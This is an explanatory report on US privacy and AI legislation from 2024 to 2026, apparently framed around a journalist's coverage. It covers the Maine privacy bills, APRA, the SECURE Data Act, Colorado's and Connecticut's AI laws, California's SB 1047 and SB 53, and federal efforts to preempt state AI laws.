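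L.L.Bean's representative argued that the bill would have prevented targeted advertising. O'Neil called such concerns unfounded and said the bill would have stopped companies from tracking people invasively, according to Maine Morning Star's *‘Death by a thousand cuts’* (2024). The retailer seems to have had a point, because the committee at first exempted targeted advertising and then reversed itself. O'Neil had said the exemption would gut her bill, since targeted advertising was defined as tracking people across websites. L.L.Bean could probably still have advertised on a hiking website, but not by following someone there from another site.

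Lobbyists and their employers filed 256 reports on O'Neil's bill and 242 on Keim's, more than on the state's supplemental budget. The House passed O'Neil's bill on April 16, 2024, but the Senate rejected it the next day by 18 votes to 15. Keim's bill also failed. Zeng and colleagues consider this a common result of industry's tactics, in which a weaker rival bill divides legislators until neither passes. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports, who supported O'Neil's bill, said it failed because there wasn't enough time to correct what businesses were saying about it. A later bill with strong data minimization rules failed in 2026. According to EPIC, it had attracted more lobbying than any other bill in Maine for two years in a row.

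### APRA and its rules on algorithms

McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with APRA, alongside Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. APRA kept many of ADPPA's provisions, including data minimization and the right to sue. It would also have set some of the first general federal rules on AI, though its text used the term "algorithms" for these systems.

Suppose a large property company used software to score people applying for apartments. APRA's early drafts would have prohibited it from using their data in a way that discriminated by race, sex, disability or certain other characteristics. If the software posed a serious risk of harm, the company would have had to carry out an impact assessment describing the possible harms and how it would reduce them. Applicants could also have opted out of having the algorithm make or help make the decision, a right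 that covered other "consequential" decisions too, such as those about jobs and credit.

A House subcommittee approved a draft in May. The version that the committee's leaders released on June 20 dropped the section on civil rights and algorithms and the opt-out, according to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*. Hunton reported that members introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 on June 25 and that the full committee planned to debate and vote on it two days later. Committee members and the public were already arriving when a Republican staff member announced that the session was canceled, according to IAPP.

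The cuts were presumably meant to win over Republicans. The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled* reported that the bill instead lost support among civil rights and privacy groups, which attacked it that week, while Republican leaders still opposed it. Axios (2024) also blamed attacks from industry. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund blame the bill's failure on disagreement over the anti-discrimination provisions, while Akin Gump blames the cancellation on Republican opposition to the right to sue. The right to sue was probably the bigger obstacle by late June, because the anti-discrimination provisions had already been removed.

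Ng's known 2024 article on privacy law, *The Man Quietly Rewriting American Privacy Law*, is about the states. Published in September, it covers Andrew Kingman, a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition who had testified against O'Neil's bill in Maine. Kingman argued that a clear state template already covered nearly a quarter of Americans and that departing from it would isolate Maine's economy.

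### One national standard or a federal minimum

Companies that complain about a patchwork of state privacy laws have also spent years helping to write them. EPIC treats this as hypocrisy, but state laws may just be the companies' second choice, since twenty nearly identical ones are almost as convenient as one federal law. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Feathers and Ng that many companies had hoped for a federal law that preempted all state privacy laws, and pushed weak state bills more actively when Congress didn't act.

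The best argument for a single national standard is that it would help small companies. A shop in Kentucky that sells online may have customers in every state, and 22 states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to supporters of a federal bill quoted in IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The shop has to work out which laws apply to it and check again whenever one changes. Google can afford this far more easily, so differing state laws could protect the largest companies from competition. A national law would also give rights to people in the other 28 states. A federal minimum would do that too, but states could still add requirements, so the shop would still have to keep track of different state laws.

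Advocates of a federal minimum worry about how rarely Congress updates its laws. The main federal law on online data collection, which protects children under 13, dates from 1998, before smartphones and social media, as Zeng and colleagues point out. If Congress had set a ceiling on privacy protections for everyone that year, California could not have passed its own law in 2018. Hawaii's consumer protection office also argued in 2026 that a ceiling would stop the state's legislature from responding to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). HIPAA is a precedent for a minimum, since it lets states set stricter rules for medical records.

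The two sides disagree more about how strict the law should be than about preemption. EPIC accepted preemption in ADPPA because it thought the bill's protections were strong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed the cancellation of the APRA vote as a chance to improve the bill's language on preemption and lawsuits, and asked for a national law like those in Texas and Virginia. A strict federal law that preempts state laws would probably protect most Americans better at first than a weak one that lets states go further, but it might not after 20 years without an update.

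### The SECURE Data Act

The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), which House Republicans proposed in 2026, is closer to what the Chamber wanted because it would prevent states from setting stricter rules. At a hearing on June 3, its supporters described it as a commonsense extension of existing state laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Ashli Watts, who runs the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the committee that "the model is proven". Kentucky's own law follows the Virginia model and got an F from EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said that the United States was competing with China to innovate.

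EPIC's testimony, given by Caitriona Fitzgerald, concentrated on consent, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill lets companies collect, use and sell sensitive data if the person agrees, without asking about each use separately. A company could put permission to process a payment and permission to sell location data in the same document, so a customer who wanted the service would have to accept both. Many states specify that accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, so the federal ceiling would be lower on this point than the protection their residents already have.

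By September 2026 there were 49 federal privacy bills, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

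## What has he reported about state AI bills and the attempts in Congress to override them?

No known article on a state AI bill carries Ng's byline, though he may have written some for Politico Pro, where most articles are open only to subscribers. He helped with the November 2025 edition of Morning Tech that covered the draft executive order against state AI laws, but his share of the work is unknown. His only known bylined article about AI is a 2025 interview with Erie Meyer, the former federal technology official.

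Two Politico articles on the subject could also be his. The Benton Institute lists *Connecticut and Colorado, two unlikely states are leading the charge* (2024) without an author. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* summarizes a Politico article of September 2, 2026 on state lawmakers without naming its author. His colleagues wrote the other Politico stories mentioned here.

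### The Erie Meyer interview

When Ng interviewed Meyer, she was about to start research on AI and regulation at Vanderbilt and Georgetown universities, according to the Benton Institute's *5 questions for Erie Meyer*. She had worked at the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main enforcers of federal consumer protection law, and her main subject was how that law already applies to AI.

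The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices without naming any technology, so a company that lies about what its chatbot can do breaks the same law as one that lies about a vacuum cleaner. Lenders must also give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, and the CFPB told them in 2022 that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them.

Meyer also discussed chatbots violating financial regulations, which can happen even if a chatbot says nothing false. For example, a customer might tell her bank's chatbot that she doesn't recognize a debit card payment. Federal rules generally require banks to investigate errors that customers report, usually within ten business days. If the chatbot just explains how to view recent payments, the bank could miss the deadline without any employee knowing that she had complained. The CFPB warned banks about this kind of failure in 2023,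 while Meyer worked at the agency.

Both sides of the argument over state AI laws can use her point. Opponents of new laws often say that existing ones are enough. But existing laws need enforcement, and in 2025 the Trump administration was trying to shrink the CFPB drastically. These laws also mostly apply after a company has treated someone badly, and they don't require AI developers to test models for dangerous abilities or publish the results. Meyer herself wants companies to face more legal risk, and The Capitol Forum published her op-ed "It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable".

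### Connecticut and Colorado

Technology companies lobbied on state AI bills early, as they had on privacy. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that software lobbyists were helping shape California's main AI bill and were in frequent contact with the Connecticut senator preparing one there. They were also talking to legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois who had not yet introduced any bills. In January 2024, Politico's subscriber guide *What You Need to Know About State AI Regulations* (Culhane and Izaguirre, 2024) linked the states' activity to Congress's failure to pass any significant AI bill in 2023.

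Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill in April 2024. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened to veto it, and it died in the House. Lamont wanted states to act together. "You shouldn't have one state doing it," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024).

Colorado passed a similar bill that May, covering AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or an apartment. If an employer used software to rank job applicants, the software's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and tell the employer about the software's risks. The employer would have had to assess the software's effects, tell applicants about the software, explain any rejection and, where feasible, let the applicant appeal to a human.

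Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but wrote to legislators about his doubts. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he pointed out that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this one covered the results of using an AI system regardless of intent. He described the act fairly, but his criticism is debatable. Software has no intentions, and an employer may not know why it ranks women lower, so a law that required proof of intent would miss most of the problem. Federal employment law has also long covered some unintentional discrimination.

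The act never took full effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. An opponent challenged it in court that spring, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The federal intervention probably hastened the replacement, but Polis had been asking for changes since 2024.

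Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global that the revisions in the new law seemed unlikely to reduce its scope much for many companies, although it requires less of those it covers than the old law did.

Two weeks later, on May 29, Lamont signed the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act sets separate requirements for several uses of AI instead of one general duty. Rachel Marmor of Holland & Knight told S&P Global that Colorado's law covers more kinds of important decisions, while Connecticut's covers more AI issues overall but focuses its rules on such decisions on employment. The two states started with nearly the same bill and ended up with quite different laws, the kind of patchwork companies complain about.

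### California's two frontier AI bills

Ng has no known byline on a story about SB 1047 or SB 53, California's frontier AI safety bills. Chase DiFeliciantonio wrote Politico's account of how the deal on SB 53 was reached.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced both bills, which concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), SB 1047 regulated how companies develop a model, while most state AI bills dealt with harmful outputs such as misinformation or discrimination. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million in damage.

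| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
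| Release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model, with no ban on release |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
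| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, rising to 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and doesn't consider the setting either, so his stated objections can't fully explain the veto. The bills differed most in how much they required of developers, and many large AI companies had opposed SB 1047.

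In between, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate approved an earlier version of SB 53 by a vote of 37 to 0.

The $500 million threshold was partly a concession to industry. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that an earlier version had applied the safety requirements to smaller companies too. In the final version, developers below the threshold have to disclose only general information. This spares startups most of the paperwork, but a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model if it has raised enough money.

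SB 53 lets each large developer decide what counts as safe enough. A company has probably complied if it publishes a weak framework and follows it, but it may have to pay a penalty if it breaks a strict one, so it has a reason to promise little. But outsiders can now compare the frameworks, and a company whose plan is much vaguer than its competitors' may have to explain why. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes critics who thought that even these requirements could be too burdensome and hold back innovation.

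State lawmakers have since returned to outside audits, which SB 53 left out. Illinois passed a law that requires them starting in 2028, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. California's legislature passed bills in 2026 to create independent organizations that verify AI systems and to make auditors register by 2029. Newsom then ordered officials to have the framework for those organizations in place by May 2027.

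### The moratorium and the executive order

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws on May 13, 2025. It covered laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Two days later, Politico's Anthony Adragna reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, planned to put a moratorium in his own AI bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) cited Adragna's article.

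The Senate's version tied the moratorium to money for broadband. Its supporters later renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. That exemption matters for Meyer's argument because a state's ordinary ban on deceptive business practices would probably have survived and still applied to chatbots. A law like SB 53 would not have survived, because it applies only to AI.

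On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax bill. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The margin overstates opposition to the idea, because senators who favored a moratorium also voted to remove it once they knew it would lose. In September Cruz told Politico that the idea was "not at all dead", as Built In reported.

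By the time of the Morning Tech edition that credits Ng, Trump and his allies wanted to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Miller wrote that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had quickly supported this. A source close to House Republican leaders told Benjamin Guggenheim, another contributor, that the difficulty was getting the leaders of both parties in both chambers to agree. Another person familiar with the talks found it "hard to see this coming together", and the attempt did fail.

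Trump signed his executive order on December 11. It singled out Colorado's 2024 act as a law that might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. The Justice Department announced its task force on January 9, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the order to face legal hurdles. The Commerce Department later missed its deadlines under the order, according to MultiState.

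Politico reported in September 2026 that lawmakers had come to see Trump's order as ineffective because the Justice Department had not brought the challenges he threatened. The department had filed no new lawsuits, but the report leaves out Colorado, where the department joined an existing case and enforcement stopped within days.

### One national rule or state action

Trump argues that companies need a single rule so that they have one place to go for approval. "They can't go to California, New York and various other places," he said when he signed the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. This poorly describes laws such as SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents and report incidents but doesn't require them to get approval to release a model.

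A better argument for preemption is that complying with different state laws is costly. ARI lobbies for AI safeguards, but it accepted that federal preemption could in principle give developers consistent rules and make compliance simpler. Technology lobbyists add, as they did about privacy, that small companies suffer most. The argument is more convincing for laws like Colorado's than for California's SB 53. An employer with offices in six states may have to follow six sets of rules on hiring software, whereas the main duties in SB 53 fall on a few very large developers that can easily afford lawyers.

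Frontier laws raise a different problem because a developer normally releases the same model everywhere, so California's rules affect people who can't vote there. The Carnegie Endowment considers California and the federal government the two authorities best able to bind frontier developers, and says the federal government has largely declined to act. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. People who think Congress should decide such questions can reasonably object to this, but Congress is as responsible for it as California.

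The coalition that defended state action in the November 2025 newsletter included labor unions, New York City's public schools and advocacy groups. State laws have an advantage over federal ones because legislators can correct mistakes sooner. Colorado replaced its act two years after passing it, while Congress has left some technology laws nearly unchanged for decades. An opponent could reply that Colorado's businesses spent those two years preparing for rules that never took effect.

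By September 2026, the industry was putting less effort into blocking state laws and more into making them alike, according to PYMNTS's summary of the Politico article. OpenAI called its version "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a common safety standard before Congress does. Lamont had asked for something close to this in 2024. As an example of how the politics had changed, the article described Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who had dropped a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from industry and the White House. He then ran for the state senate and beat an incumbent backed by Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. He now plans to bring the bill back.

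### The 2026 federal drafts

Ng has no known byline on the 2026 drafts either. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that Fortune reported met "withering criticism" from important members of both parties. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was at the same time negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over a package that would combine preemption with protections for children online and rules on deepfakes. The package would give Democrats something in exchange for overriding state laws, which the 2025 moratorium had not done. The additions would also make the bill harder to negotiate, since each has its own opponents.

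By October, Obernolte and Trahan had a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on another. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the senators seemed a long way from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would try to pass a bill of their own choosing between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. On election day, November 3, *AI is on the ballot in today's midterm elections* (Kahn, 2026) still described a showdown over federal AI regulation as only a possibility. The old Congress can pass a bill until January 3, 2027. After that, members of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it.
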